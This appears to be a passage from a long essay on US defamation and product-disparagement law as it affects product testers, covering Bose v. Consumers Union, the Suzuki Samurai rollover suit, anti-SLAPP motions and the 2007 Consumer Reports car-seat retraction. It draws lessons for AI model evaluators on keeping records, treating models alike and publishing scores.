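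The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five of the six, accepted that Seligson had heard one thing and written another. But Bose had not proved that Seligson noticed the difference when he wrote it. People often choose the wrong words for something they have perceived correctly. Stevens wrote that, on Julian's reasoning, anyone who used a malapropism might be liable, because an intelligent speaker would have to know that the word was wrong.

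Seligson's unconvincing testimony did not supply the missing proof. A court can disregard testimony it disbelieves, but it normally needs other evidence to conclude that the opposite is true. Stevens thought that Seligson had made a mistake and then refused to admit it, and that refusal at trial did not prove that he had known of the mistake in 1970.

The effect was also hard to describe, which mattered. Stevens allowed that if a writer was reporting "events that speak for themselves", a court might infer from a mismatch that the writer knew the statement was false, but a shifting impression of sound could reasonably be described in several ways. AI evaluators publish both kinds of statement. An evaluator who writes that a model "guessed", when the records show only that it answered wrongly, is in much the same position as Seligson. This part of the ruling would probably give less help to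 someone who counts 49 wrong answers and publishes 59, although an honest typing error would still not be actual malice.

### Who decides whether there was actual malice

The Supreme Court had taken the case to settle a question of procedure. Under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeals court must accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and must give weight to the judge's opportunity to watch the witnesses. Bose argued that Seligson's knowledge was a fact like any other and that Julian, who had heard him testify on six days, was entitled to decide it.

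Stevens held that the rule does not govern a finding of actual malice. Appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice with "convincing clarity", because the answer determines whether the First Amendment protects the statement. They independently review only the evidence that bears on actual malice. The rule still governs other findings, such as what the listeners heard.

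Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, objected that what an author knew on a given day is purely a question of fact. Appeals courts defer to trial courts about a defendant's state of mind even in criminal cases, where the burden of proof is higher. He argued that judges who have only a transcript are poorly placed to decide whether a witness is lying, and that requiring clear and convincing evidence already protects publishers from mistaken findings. He also found it ironic that a rule meant to protect criticism of public officials should excuse false statements about a loudspeaker. Justice Byron White, in a separate dissent, agreed that actual knowledge was a question of fact and wanted the appeals court to reconsider the case under the proper standard.

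Rehnquist's point about witnesses is a good one, and the First Circuit had given Bose grounds for it. Bownes had cited testimony by Monte Florman, the technical director who approved the article, although Julian had called Florman "wholly untrustworthy". But Stevens accepted all of Julian's purely factual findings and concluded that they did not prove actual malice, so his argument did not depend on believing Florman or Seligson. He also remarked that Julian's contrary finding might have failed under the ordinary rule too.

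Independent review means that one sceptical judge or jury doesn't make the final decision in a tester's case. But the tester may have to wait a long time to benefit from it, since the Supreme Court didn't rule until 13 years after Bose sued.

### The recordings that Bose never received

The transcript of the 1983 U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Bose Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* includes a complaint from Bose's lawyer, Charles Hieken, that had little to do with Rule 52(a). Hieken told the justices that Amar Bose had visited Consumers Union in June 1970 and explained that wandering instruments were scientifically impossible. According to Hieken, the loudspeakers were there and a demonstration would have taken half an hour to set up, but Florman refused to give one. Hieken said Amar Bose then asked which recordings the listeners had used, and Seligson promised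 to supply them but never did.

This counted against Consumers Union at the damages trial. Bose could partly answer the warning about amplifier power by showing that a smaller amplifier was adequate. Caffrey found that it could not answer the claim about wandering instruments in the same way, because Bose did not know which records to play and customers would still worry that the effect might appear with other records at home. This was one reason he concluded that the sentence had put off many buyers.

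A demonstration might also have shortened the dispute. Seligson would have had to point to where the sound of the violin seemed to move, as he did in court a decade later, and Consumers Union could have corrected the sentence in its next issue. Its lawyer, Michael Pollet, told the Supreme Court that the whole case now centred on "the alleged slip of a single preposition". Bose objected to much else in the review and might have sued anyway, but it would not have had the one claim on which it won at trial.

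Gaps in the records also led Bose to accuse the engineers of inventing a test. Consumers Union could not produce the tape of the cricket noise, and the data book for that test was dated December 1970, seven months after the review. Julian believed the engineers, partly because they could describe the test in detail. Bose also alleged tampering because someone had disconnected one of the nine speakers in a cabinet, but electrical measurements from 1969 confirmed that all nine had been working at the time of the tests.

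Julian could not tell who was right about amplifier power. Both sides agreed that the matter was easy to measure, but neither had measured it under the original test conditions. Consumers Union tried but used a different type of recording. It won the point only because Bose had the burden of proof.

An AI evaluator can keep much better records than a listening panel could in 1970, but it has less control over the product. Consumers Union still had its 901s at trial, whereas a developer can change or withdraw a model within months. Unless the evaluator has saved the questions, settings, model version and full responses, it may be unable to repeat its test when a lawyer asks for a demonstration.

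### Product claims since 1984

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the First Amendment requires actual malice in product disparagement cases. Julian had ruled that it does when the manufacturer is a public figure, and that Bose was a public figure with respect to the 901. Bose had advertised the system heavily and sought out reviews, and by its own estimate had distributed at least a million copies of each of seven reviews. Bose accepted both rulings on appeal. It had little to lose by doing so at that stage, because it had already won under the harder standard. The Court therefore assumed that the standard applied and added, "We express no view on that ruling."

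A manufacturer can still argue that it should have to prove only negligence. That standard might have changed the result in this case, because a careful editor would probably have asked what "about the room" meant.

Lower courts, including the one that heard Suzuki's later suit against Consumers Union, have mostly applied the actual malice standard to statements about products. In 1985 the New Jersey Superior Court heard a claim against a newspaper, a reporter and a chemical laboratory over a story saying that bottled "spring water" was not pure spring water. The court acknowledged that the Supreme Court had said it was not deciding the question, but believed that *Bose* "implicitly extends" the standard to products. New Jersey's highest court upheld the result a year later on state-law grounds. Massachusetts, where Bose had sued, was slower to settle its law. In an appeal from a $4.5 million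 jury award in a dispute between two medical companies, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit noted that the state's courts had not decided whether malice was part of the claim.

The most useful recent example for evaluators is *Pecos River Talc LLC v. Theresa Swain Emory, et al* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. A subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson sued three pathologists over an article about 75 people with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The pathologists wrote that cosmetic talc was the patients' only known exposure to asbestos and that none of the patients were among the 33 in an earlier study. Eight of the 75 had been in that study. An AI evaluator could easily make a similar mistake by describing test questions as new when some had appeared in an older benchmark.

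The company lost in August 2026 because it could not show actual malice. It relied on emails in which one author, Theresa Emory, listed possible duplicates, and argued that they proved she had serious doubts. The court read them as evidence that she was trying to get the number right, because she had acted on them. She had compared the two studies' tables, telephoned the earlier study's author and removed four patients, but had missed others.

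The authors' wording was also in dispute. According to Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Mistakes Are Not Malice* (2026), an internal spreadsheet described patients with no other "significant" exposures, while the public version used the word "known" instead. The court accepted that the authors used the two words to mean the same thing. Seligson had made a similar claim for "about" and "along", but these authors had emails from the time to support theirs.

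However, their records were incomplete. Law360's *Pecos River Talc LLC v. Emory et al* reports that in March 2026 the judge penalised one of the doctors for deleting emails he had a legal duty to keep, and ruled that the jury would be told. The case ended before a jury could hear it, but it still lasted 18 months after the court refused to dismiss the trade libel claim, a decision covered in *J&J's talc subsidiary can bring trade libel but not Lanham Act claims* (2025).

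Some courts protect scientific criticism in another way. In *TC Heartland LLC v. Susan S. Schiffman*, the maker of the sweetener Splenda brought a defamation suit against a scientist who had commented publicly on her own research, and she countersued. Judge Eagles (2026) ruled against both. A legal commentary, *We need federal anti-SLAPP law* (2026), attributes this outcome to the principle that scientists, not courts, should resolve scientific disputes.

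### Challenges to the actual malice rule

*Bose* protects testers only as long as the actual malice rule survives, and plaintiffs have repeatedly asked the Supreme Court to abandon that rule. In March 2025 the Court declined to hear an appeal by the casino developer Steve Wynn, who had sued the Associated Press. In June 2026 it rejected a petition from the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who wanted to revive a $300 million suit against CNN and had asked the justices to reconsider *New York Times v. Sullivan* (Law360, *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*). Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) welcomed the refusal because it helped preserve protection for speech.

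The rule therefore stands, but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and the next petition could succeed. The Court could also keep *Sullivan* but decide that it does not extend to claims about products. It could do so without overruling *Bose*, which left that question open. Testers in states that require malice under their own law would keep some protection either way.

The rule still does not protect a publisher from a private plaintiff who can prove negligence. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, because the New York Times had wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting. The verdict was the newspaper's first libel defeat in more than 60 years. Kennedy, in *Times v. Sullivan*, attributes it to the difference between public and private figures.

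## Suzuki, Isuzu and Sharper Image: what a lawsuit costs a tester

Bose won at trial over one sentence. The Japanese carmaker Suzuki sued Consumers Union in 1996 over the test itself, alleging that the testers had altered a driving course to make its Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle (SUV), tip over. The suit lasted eight years and ended without a trial. Isuzu, another carmaker, brought a similar suit that reached a jury. The retailer Sharper Image sued over reviews of an air cleaner and lost in little more than a year, because by then Consumers Union could use California's anti-SLAPP law.

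### The Samurai test

Suzuki introduced the Samurai in the United States in 1985 and had sold about 150,000 by 1988. Some reviewers liked it, but news stories had described it as unstable, and in February 1988 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate. At Consumers Union, a manager rolled the organization's Samurai onto its side at 15 mph on a snow-covered gravel road while the staff were breaking it in.

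In *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went through the later tests almost run by run. Consumers Union had used the same emergency course since 1973. Traffic cones marked out a lane with an obstacle in it. The driver started to swerve left 60 feet before the obstacle, as if a child had run into the road, and had to return to the lane within 60 feet of passing it.

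On 20 April 1988 two of the organisation's drivers took the Samurai through this course 37 times. Kevin Sheehan drove it with outriggers, which work like training wheels, and wrote that it "never felt like it would tip over". Rick Small drove it without them and rated it above the other three vehicles tested that day. David Pittle, the technical director, then drove it too. He was not a test driver, and later said he had wanted to find out how a small SUV handled. On his tenth run two wheels left the ground. According to the magazine, he had swung out wider than necessary and then had to turn back more sharply than the regular drivers had.

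Robert Knoll, the head of car testing, changed the course to reproduce what had happened to Pittle. Drivers began swerving 50 feet before the obstacle instead of 60, and the obstacle was three feet farther left. Sheehan was afraid to drive the Samurai on the new course, so Fred Wood replaced him.

| Date in 1988 | Course | Vehicle and driver | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Standard | Samurai, Sheehan | 16 | No tip |
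| 20 April | Standard | Samurai, Small | 21 | No tip |
| 20 April | Standard | Samurai, Pittle | 10 | Tipped on the 10th run |
| 20 April | Standard | Jeep Cherokee, Jeep Wrangler, Isuzu Trooper II | – | No tip |
| 26 April | Altered | Samurai, Wood | 15 | Tipped on the 15th run |
| 26 April | Altered | Samurai, Small | 2 | Tipped on the 2nd run, at 40 mph |
| 26 April | Altered | Isuzu Trooper II | 4 | No tip, but hit cones on three runs |
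| 26 April | Altered | Jeep Wrangler | – | No tip |
| 12 May | Altered | Samurai, Small | 5 | Tipped on the 5th run |
| 12 May | Altered | Samurai, Wood | 2 | Tipped on the 2nd run |
| 12 May | Altered | Jeep Wrangler, Jeep Cherokee, Ford Festiva | – | No tip |

Suzuki had meanwhile released a version of the Samurai with softer suspension. Consumers Union tested that version too and reported that it rolled onto its outriggers at 38 mph. The July 1988 issue of *Consumer Reports* rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable" under the headline "Warning: The Suzuki rolls over too easily".

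### Suzuki's evidence of a predetermined result

Suzuki did not sue in 1988. But Consumers Union referred to the rating at least 24 times over the next eight years, and its 60th anniversary issue in January 1996 included a photograph of the Samurai on two wheels, with a caption about the discovery that the car "easily rolls over in turns". Suzuki sued for product disparagement that April.

By then it was too late to sue over the original article, but a publisher that repeats a statement in a new issue usually gives its subject a new chance to sue. US courts generally treat a web page that stays up unchanged as a single publication, but an evaluator that repeats an AI model's old score in a new report is publishing it again.

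Much of Suzuki's evidence was what the staff had said at the track. Ron Denison, a former employee, testified that Irwin Landau, the magazine's editorial director, grew impatient during the uneventful runs and told Sheehan, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Landau later wrote the first draft of the article. When the wheels lifted on Pittle's run, an onlooker shouted "yeah!" On the videotape of 26 April, Knoll says after the first tip on the altered course, "That's it. That looked pretty good." After the next one, a technician says, "All right Ricky baby." On 12 May Pittle worried aloud that the car would stay upright, saying, "Can't you just see it, we get no lift off the ground."

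Consumers Union made this worse during the lawsuit. Five employees signed an affidavit saying that the voice congratulating Small was Denison's, which would have embarrassed the main witness against Consumers Union. The technician, Joseph Nappi, later admitted that the voice was his. Consumers Union had an innocent explanation, and the judges did not need to settle the matter, but a jury would probably have wanted to hear about it.

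At a press conference in June 1988, Pittle called the altered course "benign" and claimed the other vehicles had got through it with a "yawn". He later conceded that his description of the course was inaccurate. Suzuki pointed out that the Trooper had hit cones on three of its four runs.

Suzuki also suggested that Consumers Union had a financial motive. Around the time of the test, Consumers Union spent about $30 million on a new headquarters and went heavily into debt, and it later used the Samurai story in its fundraising. Consumers Union replied that the press conference had reduced sales of the magazine.

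### Why two judges wanted a jury to decide

The judge ended the case before trial because she thought no reasonable jury could find clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. An appeals panel reversed her two to one in June 2002 and issued amended opinions in May 2003.

Judge Wallace Tashima wrote the main opinion. At this stage of a case, judges must read the evidence in the way that most favours the plaintiff. Tashima accepted that the testers might have been good sceptical watchdogs, but he thought a jury could also conclude that they had rigged the test. He based this on when they altered the course, how they kept driving the Samurai until it tipped and how they reacted when it did. If they had rigged it, they would have had reason to know that their report was unreliable. The financial motive could not prove actual malice by itself, but he thought it made the rigging more believable.

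He also found fault with Consumers Union's reply to NHTSA, published in the magazine's November issue. NHTSA had rejected the Center for Auto Safety's petition in September 1988. It had criticised the Consumers Union test for relying on the driver's skill and influence, and said someone could probably make any light utility vehicle roll over this way. Tashima thought most of the reply was reasonable, but it did not address the driver's effect. A jury could infer that Consumers Union had avoided looking into this because it feared what it would find.

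Judge Susan Graber agreed that the case should continue, but she thought only two of the dozens of statements Suzuki had challenged should go to a jury. One was the anniversary caption, because the evidence could show that the Samurai did not roll over "easily" but "had to be coaxed". The other came from an August 1996 background paper, which said that Consumers Union had developed the altered course because it had discovered the car's tendency to roll over. Graber thought a jury could find that Consumers Union had instead designed the course to produce the rollovers.

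### Kozinski's dissent

Consumers Union asked the full court to rehear the case, and a majority of the eligible judges refused. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, and ten colleagues joined him. If Consumers Union had to go to trial after explaining its methods so thoroughly, he wrote, "this is the death of consumer ratings."

Kozinski relied mainly on the rule that protects an opinion published with the facts behind it. He thought the rule would protect even a rating based on a Ouija board, if the magazine disclosed that basis. The 1988 article, about 6,500 words long, reported that the Samurai had done well on the standard course, that someone who did not normally drive the course had then tipped the vehicle, and that the testers had altered the course in response. It also gave the distances.

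He also defended the alteration as good research. He gave the example of testers who hear that a clothes dryer sometimes causes fires. Their standard load dries safely, so they try more flammable fabrics, and one brand of dryer sets them alight while the others do not. He wrote that nobody would call that a fraud. He didn't think the remarks on the tape proved actual malice either, because they showed at most that the staff were biased, expecting the Samurai to fail and being glad when it did.

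Kozinski accepted that the drivers were a possible source of error. But he argued that a test with human drivers is closer to what happens on a road, and that if Consumers Union had used a robot, Suzuki would have complained about that instead. NHTSA's recent work gave his argument some support. In 2000 Congress ordered the agency to develop a driving test for rollovers, and one of the tests it then considered was Consumers Union's double lane change. The tests it eventually proposed still used human drivers, though with fewer turns of the wheel.

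Finally, he argued that appeal judges would have to review any finding of actual malice for themselves, as they had in *Bose*, so a trial was pointless if they could already tell that they would overturn a verdict for Suzuki.

### Was it fair to change the course?

Kozinski has the better argument about the course. Consumers Union had previously tested 500 vehicles without a rollover, and a test that every vehicle passes cannot separate stable vehicles from unstable ones. Pittle's tenth run gave the testers a specific reason to try sharper turns. They then put competing vehicles through the same turns and told readers what they had changed. The Samurai tipped on the altered course and the other vehicles did not. That difference counts even if the testers intended to cause a rollover, an intention that Tashima thought could undermine everything Consumers Union reported afterwards.

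The number of attempts is a better ground for criticism. The Samurai tipped four times in 24 runs on the altered course, counting runs up to the moments when it tipped. The Trooper made only four runs. At a one-in-six risk per run, a vehicle as unstable as the Samurai would have stayed upright for all four 48% of the time. This calculation is rough because the risk must have varied with the driver and the speed, but four runs could not show that the Trooper was much more stable than the Samurai. The passage of the article that Kozinski quoted gave the speeds on the altered course but not the number of runs, so readers could not have worked this out. Consumers Union's later record is more convincing, because only one other vehicle, a 1996 Trooper, tipped in eight more years of SUV testing.

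The test also could not show how often owners would roll the car over, and the accident data were mixed. Consumers Union cited federal data in which the Samurai rolled over in 64% of its single-vehicle accidents in 1986, more than twice the average for SUVs. But NHTSA counted six fatal rollovers per 100,000 Samurais on the road, against 19 for the Ford Bronco II, and a 1992 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put the Samurai's rollover rate below that of many other SUVs. The magazine had good support for saying that the Samurai tipped on its course and the other cars did not. The course results alone were not enough to support the article's conclusion that the car was "unfit for its intended use", though the magazine had at least printed its reasons.

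Graber was right to treat the anniversary caption differently. Kozinski argued that readers would take "easily" to mean "easily for a vehicle of this kind", and that the caption referred back to the full article. But that article was more than seven years old, and few readers in 1996 probably had a copy. The caption gave them the conclusion but left out the cones, the distances and the 37 clean runs. Pittle's word "benign" had the same weakness.

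AI evaluators often have to alter a test midway, because models improve until they all pass it. An evaluator that sees a model break a safety rule once can reasonably write harder prompts aimed at the same weakness. It should then give every model the same prompts and the same number of attempts, and publish how many of each it used. An evaluator that tries 200 prompts on one model and 20 on its competitor repeats the problem with the Trooper test. In court, a message to a colleague reading "finally got it to fail" would sound much like "That looked pretty good."

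### The settlement with Suzuki

The Supreme Court declined to hear Consumers Union's appeal in November 2003, and the case went back to the trial court. The two sides settled on 8 July 2004. According to *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004), neither side paid the other or admitted fault.

Their statements dealt with the word Graber had picked out. They said Consumers Union had never meant to suggest that the Samurai easily rolls over "in routine driving conditions". Suzuki recognised Consumers Union's "stated commitment" to objective testing, and Consumers Union recognised Suzuki's stated commitment to making safe vehicles. The word "stated" meant that neither side had to agree that the other lived up to its commitment.

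Suzuki and Consumers Union both claimed a limited victory. After eight years of litigation, Suzuki had obtained a public clarification and an appeals court ruling that a jury could find the test rigged. Richard Samp of the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported Suzuki in court, told the Reporters Committee that libel plaintiffs often want a statement that redeems their name more than they want money. Consumers Union had paid no damages and had not withdrawn its rating.

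### What the Isuzu jury decided

Isuzu had sued over the 1996 report on its Trooper. In 1999 a federal judge in California refused to end the case before trial, relying heavily on what NHTSA had written about the Samurai test in 1988. In the judge's view, Consumers Union knew that its results depended significantly on the driver's skill.

The jury gave its verdict in Los Angeles in April 2000. Press reports at the time said that it found eight of the 17 statements Isuzu had challenged to be false, found reckless disregard for the truth, and therefore actual malice, in only one of the eight, and awarded no damages.

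Eight findings of falsity are embarrassing for an organisation that sells accurate information, and a company that mainly wanted vindication could be fairly satisfied with them. But the verdict also suggests that a tester has considerable protection even after a jury finds parts of its report wrong. Consumers Union would have been in much more danger if Isuzu had needed to prove only carelessness and could have traced lost sales to a particular sentence, as Bose did.

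### What the two suits cost

Kozinski cited a *Los Angeles Times* report that by September 1999 Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million defending itself against the two carmakers, and that they had spent more than $25 million between them. That was before the Isuzu trial and almost five years before the settlement with Suzuki, so the final costs must have been higher.

The defence cost Consumers Union about $3 million a year between Suzuki's complaint and September 1999, which it could afford with an income of over $100 million. An AI evaluator with an annual budget of $5 million would have to spend more than half of it on lawyers.

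Insurance can spread the cost, but Kozinski doubted that it solved the problem, because insurers charge more to publishers that are likely to be sued. He counted about a dozen published cases brought by companies unhappy with Consumers Union's reviews. A tester that wins such a case usually cannot recover its legal fees, because in the United States each side pays its own lawyers unless a contract or a law, such as an anti-SLAPP law, provides otherwise.

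### How Sharper Image lost

Sharper Image sold the Ionic Breeze, an air cleaner that used an electric charge instead of a fan. *Consumer Reports* reviewed it in 2002 and 2003 and found it ineffective. In 2003 Sharper Image sued in federal court in San Francisco, arguing that the magazine's test suited machines with fans and was unfair to one that cleaned the air slowly and continuously.

Consumers Union responded with an anti-SLAPP motion. Under California's law, the procedure in a state court runs as follows:

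1. The defendant files the motion, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. This freezes discovery unless the judge finds good cause to allow some.
2. The defendant shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, such as a published test of a widely sold product.
3. The plaintiff then has to produce evidence for every part of its claim, including falsity and, if it is a public figure, actual malice. The judge does not decide which witnesses to believe, but asks whether the plaintiff's evidence would be enough to win if a jury accepted it.
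4. The loser may have to pay. A plaintiff whose claim is struck out owes the defendant's legal fees, while a defendant who files a frivolous motion owes the plaintiff's fees for opposing it.
5. Either side can appeal immediately, and the claim normally goes no further until the appeal is over.

Sharper Image failed at the third step. In November 2004 Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that it had not shown a reasonable probability of proving the disputed statements false. It had shown that other tests were possible, but not that Consumers Union's test was invalid. She dismissed the case, and Sharper Image paid Consumers Union $525,000 for its legal costs.

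Suzuki sued three years before the Ninth Circuit confirmed, in *Newsham v. Lockheed* (1999), that defendants could use the California law in federal court. An early motion might not have saved Consumers Union anyway, because Suzuki had a former employee's testimony and a videotape, while Sharper Image had only a disagreement about method. But plaintiffs usually get tapes and driver logs through discovery, and a motion that freezes discovery may end a case before they see any, which helps honest testers but could also protect dishonest ones.

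### Where anti-SLAPP laws fall short

The California law does not protect everything a tester writes. In *FilmOn.com v. DoubleVerify* (2019), an internet television company sued a firm that rated websites for advertisers in confidential reports. California's Supreme Court held that the anti-SLAPP law didn't protect the reports, because the firm had written them for clients' private business use and they contributed nothing to public debate. An evaluator that publishes a ranking and also sells private assessments could therefore have an early defence for the ranking but not for the assessments. An anti-SLAPP motion also doesn't work against federal claims, such as those under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

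Other states offer less. In 2025 about a dozen states, including North Carolina, had no anti-SLAPP law, and the laws in the rest differ in which speech they cover and whether they stop discovery. Congress has not passed a federal one. The scientist in the Splenda case had to defend herself in North Carolina for about three years. *We need federal anti-SLAPP law* notes that a strong anti-SLAPP law could have made the company pay her costs.

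A tester sued in federal court may not be protected by a state's anti-SLAPP law, even a strong one. Federal judges apply state law to questions such as what counts as libel, but they follow federal rules of procedure, and they disagree about whether an anti-SLAPP motion is a matter of procedure. The federal appeals courts that cover New York, Texas, Georgia and Washington, D.C. have refused to apply such motions, mainly because the federal rules already set out when a judge may end a case early and do not require plaintiffs to show at the outset that they will probably win.

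The Ninth Circuit still allows anti-SLAPP motions but has weakened them. Since 2018 it has required judges to permit discovery when a defendant challenges the plaintiff's evidence, not just its legal argument. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), the court ended defendants' right to appeal immediately when a federal judge denies the motion. A tester in Consumers Union's position could still beat Sharper Image in San Francisco today, but might have to hand over years of documents first.

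Much therefore depends on where a company can sue. OpenAI and METR are both based in California, so an ordinary defamation claim by OpenAI against METR would normally belong in state court, where METR could use the full procedure. OpenAI could get into federal court by adding a federal claim. A developer from another state could often sue there without one.

Some defendants can recover their legal fees in federal court even where they cannot use a special motion. The *Wall Street Journal* is trying to do so under Florida's anti-SLAPP law. International Business Times UK's *Trump Faces Legal Setback* (2026) reported in December that the newspaper had asked for more than $1 million in legal expenses after a judge dismissed Donald Trump's defamation suit over its reporting on Jeffrey Epstein. The amount gives an idea of what a prominent defendant can spend on a case that never reaches trial.

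### The $1 billion suit against Elsevier

Also in North Carolina, Global Plasma Solutions, a maker of air-cleaning equipment, sued the scientific publisher Elsevier in 2022. During the pandemic, the company heavily marketed a technology that releases charged particles into ventilation systems, and promoted a test in which the technology reduced a strain of the coronavirus on surfaces by 99% within 30 minutes. A 2021 study in Elsevier's journal *Building and Environment* reported that the device had little effect on indoor air quality and might produce harmful irritants. Global Plasma demanded a retraction and, when it did not get one, sued for $1 billion.

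Global Plasma's evidence of a predetermined result resembled Suzuki's. According to Retraction Watch's *Defamation suit demanding Elsevier retract paper heads closer to trial*, the lead author, Yicheng Zeng, had emailed the study's senior researcher, Brent Stephens, results suggesting that the device worked. Stephens replied, "I would just suggest ignoring those bins", and later wrote that "our story is strong now". Global Plasma also alleged that Stephens was working with a competitor's former executive to steer customers away from it. It sued the competitor and the executive separately and settled on undisclosed terms.

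Stephens and Zeng were not defendants. Elsevier argued that it could not be liable for the decisions of an independent editor and reviewers, and that choosing a flawed method would not be defamation. Global Plasma replied that two of the three reviewers had recommended against publication, though no document in the public court record supports this. In May 2024 a magistrate judge found Global Plasma's allegation of actual malice plausible enough for the case to continue, and in July 2025 the chief judge agreed.

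The two sides then fought over documents. By August 2026 the court file had 287 entries, and Judge Kenneth Bell of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina dealt with five disputed motions at once in *Global Plasma Solutions, Inc. v. Elsevier Ltd* (2026). Global Plasma wanted Elsevier to search its records on thousands of journals for any mention of "defamation" and to hand over material from its internal investigations. Bell limited both searches to *Building and Environment* and ten other journals. He also made Elsevier say directly whether it considered particular claims in the article true. Elsevier had tried to avoid answering by saying it was a publisher, not an expert.

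Elsevier had also been unreasonable. It wanted to question five more witnesses because Global Plasma had increased its damages claim. Bell asked, "Were the Defendants not truly concerned about the first billion dollars in claimed damages?" He ordered Elsevier to pay $10,000, partly for demanding internal messages that, according to a sworn statement, did not exist.

Courts have usually been sympathetic to publishers in such disputes. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a drug company's trade libel suit against the American Society of Anesthesiologists, ruling that peer-reviewed scientific articles are protected opinions unless they are fraudulent. But the gym company CrossFit won $4 million in 2019 over a study published by the National Strength and Conditioning Association. The association itself trained fitness instructors, so it had a commercial interest in the result, and it withheld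 and destroyed evidence during the case.

When Global Plasma first asked for a retraction, the journal's editor, Qingyan Chen, told the company it could sue but was "likely to fail". Retraction Watch's *Federal U.S. judge tosses $1 billion defamation lawsuit against Elsevier* (2026) reported that the court had ended the case in October, after more than four years, because Global Plasma's evidence was too weak to put before a jury. The trial would have begun on 7 December 2026.

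## Disputes over method: child seats, face analysis and legal research software

A company that objects to a test result can dispute it publicly instead of suing, arguing that the tester used the wrong conditions, an old version or the wrong product. Such objections are sometimes right. In January 2007, a government agency showed that *Consumer Reports* had run a crash test at about twice the intended speed, and the magazine withdrew its report. Amazon and the legal publisher Thomson Reuters later made similar objections to tests of their AI products, with less success.

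### The infant car seats

The February 2007 issue of *Consumer Reports*, released on 4 January, covered 12 infant seats that snap into a base fixed to the car. The federal standard required only a simulated frontal crash at 30 mph. Consumers Union wanted to test the seats at the speeds the government used to rate cars, 35 mph from the front and 38 mph from the side. It had no crash laboratory, so it hired Calspan, a company in Buffalo. According to Edmunds' *Are Infants Safe in Their Car Seats?*, seven seats failed the front test and eight failed the side test, four of them by coming off their bases. The magazine wrote that nine of the 12 had "failed disastrously" and recommended only two.

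The side test went wrong because of a misunderstanding about what the 38 mph referred to. It is the speed of the vehicle that does the hitting, but the child sits in the other one. If both vehicles weigh the same and move off together, they share the momentum:

speed of the struck car = 38 mph × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 19 mph

Calspan strapped each infant seat to a bench on a sled. The sled should have reached about 19 mph, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it went about twice that fast, which simulated another vehicle hitting the car at 70 to 80 mph. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, so the seats had faced a far more violent crash than the magazine described.

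Shortly before publication, Consumers Union had shown its results to NHTSA, the road safety agency that had criticised its Samurai test. The Safety Record's *How Consumer's Union Shocking Child Seat Tests Forced the Recall* describes a brief meeting, after the issue was finished, at which officials watched the crash videos and asked few questions. But the officials also requested the test data, which Consumers Union supplied, and the data revealed the true speed. NHTSA then ran its own side test on 11 of the 12 seats, and all stayed on their bases.

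Consumer Reports (2007) said it had received NHTSA's information on a Tuesday night and Wednesday morning. On Thursday, 18 January, it withdrew the whole report, including the front test, whose method the agency did not dispute. It asked readers to suspend judgement on individual seats and reminded them that any seat was safer than none. It also wrote to nearly six million subscribers to apologise.

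Two outside experts, a former NHTSA research director and a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, then reviewed what had happened. They read the project's documents and interviewed staff at the magazine, the laboratory and NHTSA. They blamed the decision to develop a complicated new test without much outside advice. That decision stemmed partly from Consumers Union's policy of limiting contact with government and industry to protect its independence.

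The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007) lists the changes that followed. The magazine would consult outside experts, including some from industry, when designing major new tests. It would tell readers whenever it had used an outside laboratory, as it had for 11% of the previous year's tests, and might hire a consultant to check the laboratory's work. It would examine more closely any results that did not fit real-world data. Jim Guest, the president of Consumers Union, would personally approve any report that rated a product "Not Acceptable" or questioned a whole group of products.

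Guest told Fitzgerald (2007), in *Consumer Reports vows to do better*, that the organisation could consult people about a planned test without sharing its final protocol or results in advance. This was a sensible limit, though manufacturers might have wanted more. A crash engineer consulted on the plan could have spotted the wrong sled speed before anyone knew which seats would fail and had a reason to dispute the speed.

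The faulty test had nevertheless pointed to a real problem with one seat. The Evenflo Discovery had done worst, and it was the only seat that Consumers Union also failed at 30 mph. Regulators disputed how Consumers Union had judged that failure, so in March it withdrew the rating and its call for a recall. All the seats passed when it retested them that spring using only the federal frontal test. But during 2007 NHTSA put infant seats with separate bases into real cars for 38 side-impact tests, and only the Discovery came off its base, in four of the tests. In February 2008 Evenflo recalled 1.1 million seats. In its letter to owners, Evenflo (2008) offered an extra fastener and maintained that the seats met every government standard.

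Consumers Union was still right to withdraw the report, because it could not tell from a 38 mph sled test how the Discovery would behave in an ordinary side collision. But parents who took the withdrawal as proof that the seat was safe were mistaken. Consumers Union also stopped simulating side impacts until experts agreed on a method. Sally Greenberg, its product safety lawyer at the time, later said the mistake had made the organization "a bit gun shy".

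### How buyers reacted to the rating and the retraction

It is usually hard to know whether a rating changes what people buy, because good products tend to get good ratings and would have sold well anyway. But the speed error made the child seat ratings nearly random, so they were unrelated to what buyers already believed about each seat. This allowed Uri Simonsohn, a professor at the Wharton business school, to study the ratings' effect in *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports*, which examined 5,471 online car seat auctions held before, during and after the two weeks in which the ratings stood.

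Knowledge at Wharton reported that each place a seat gained or lost in the ratings moved its auction price by about 3%. A four-place drop, the average change, lowered the price by 12%. After the retraction, prices almost immediately returned to their earlier level, except for the Evenflo seat, whose failure at 30 mph did not depend on the faulty side test.

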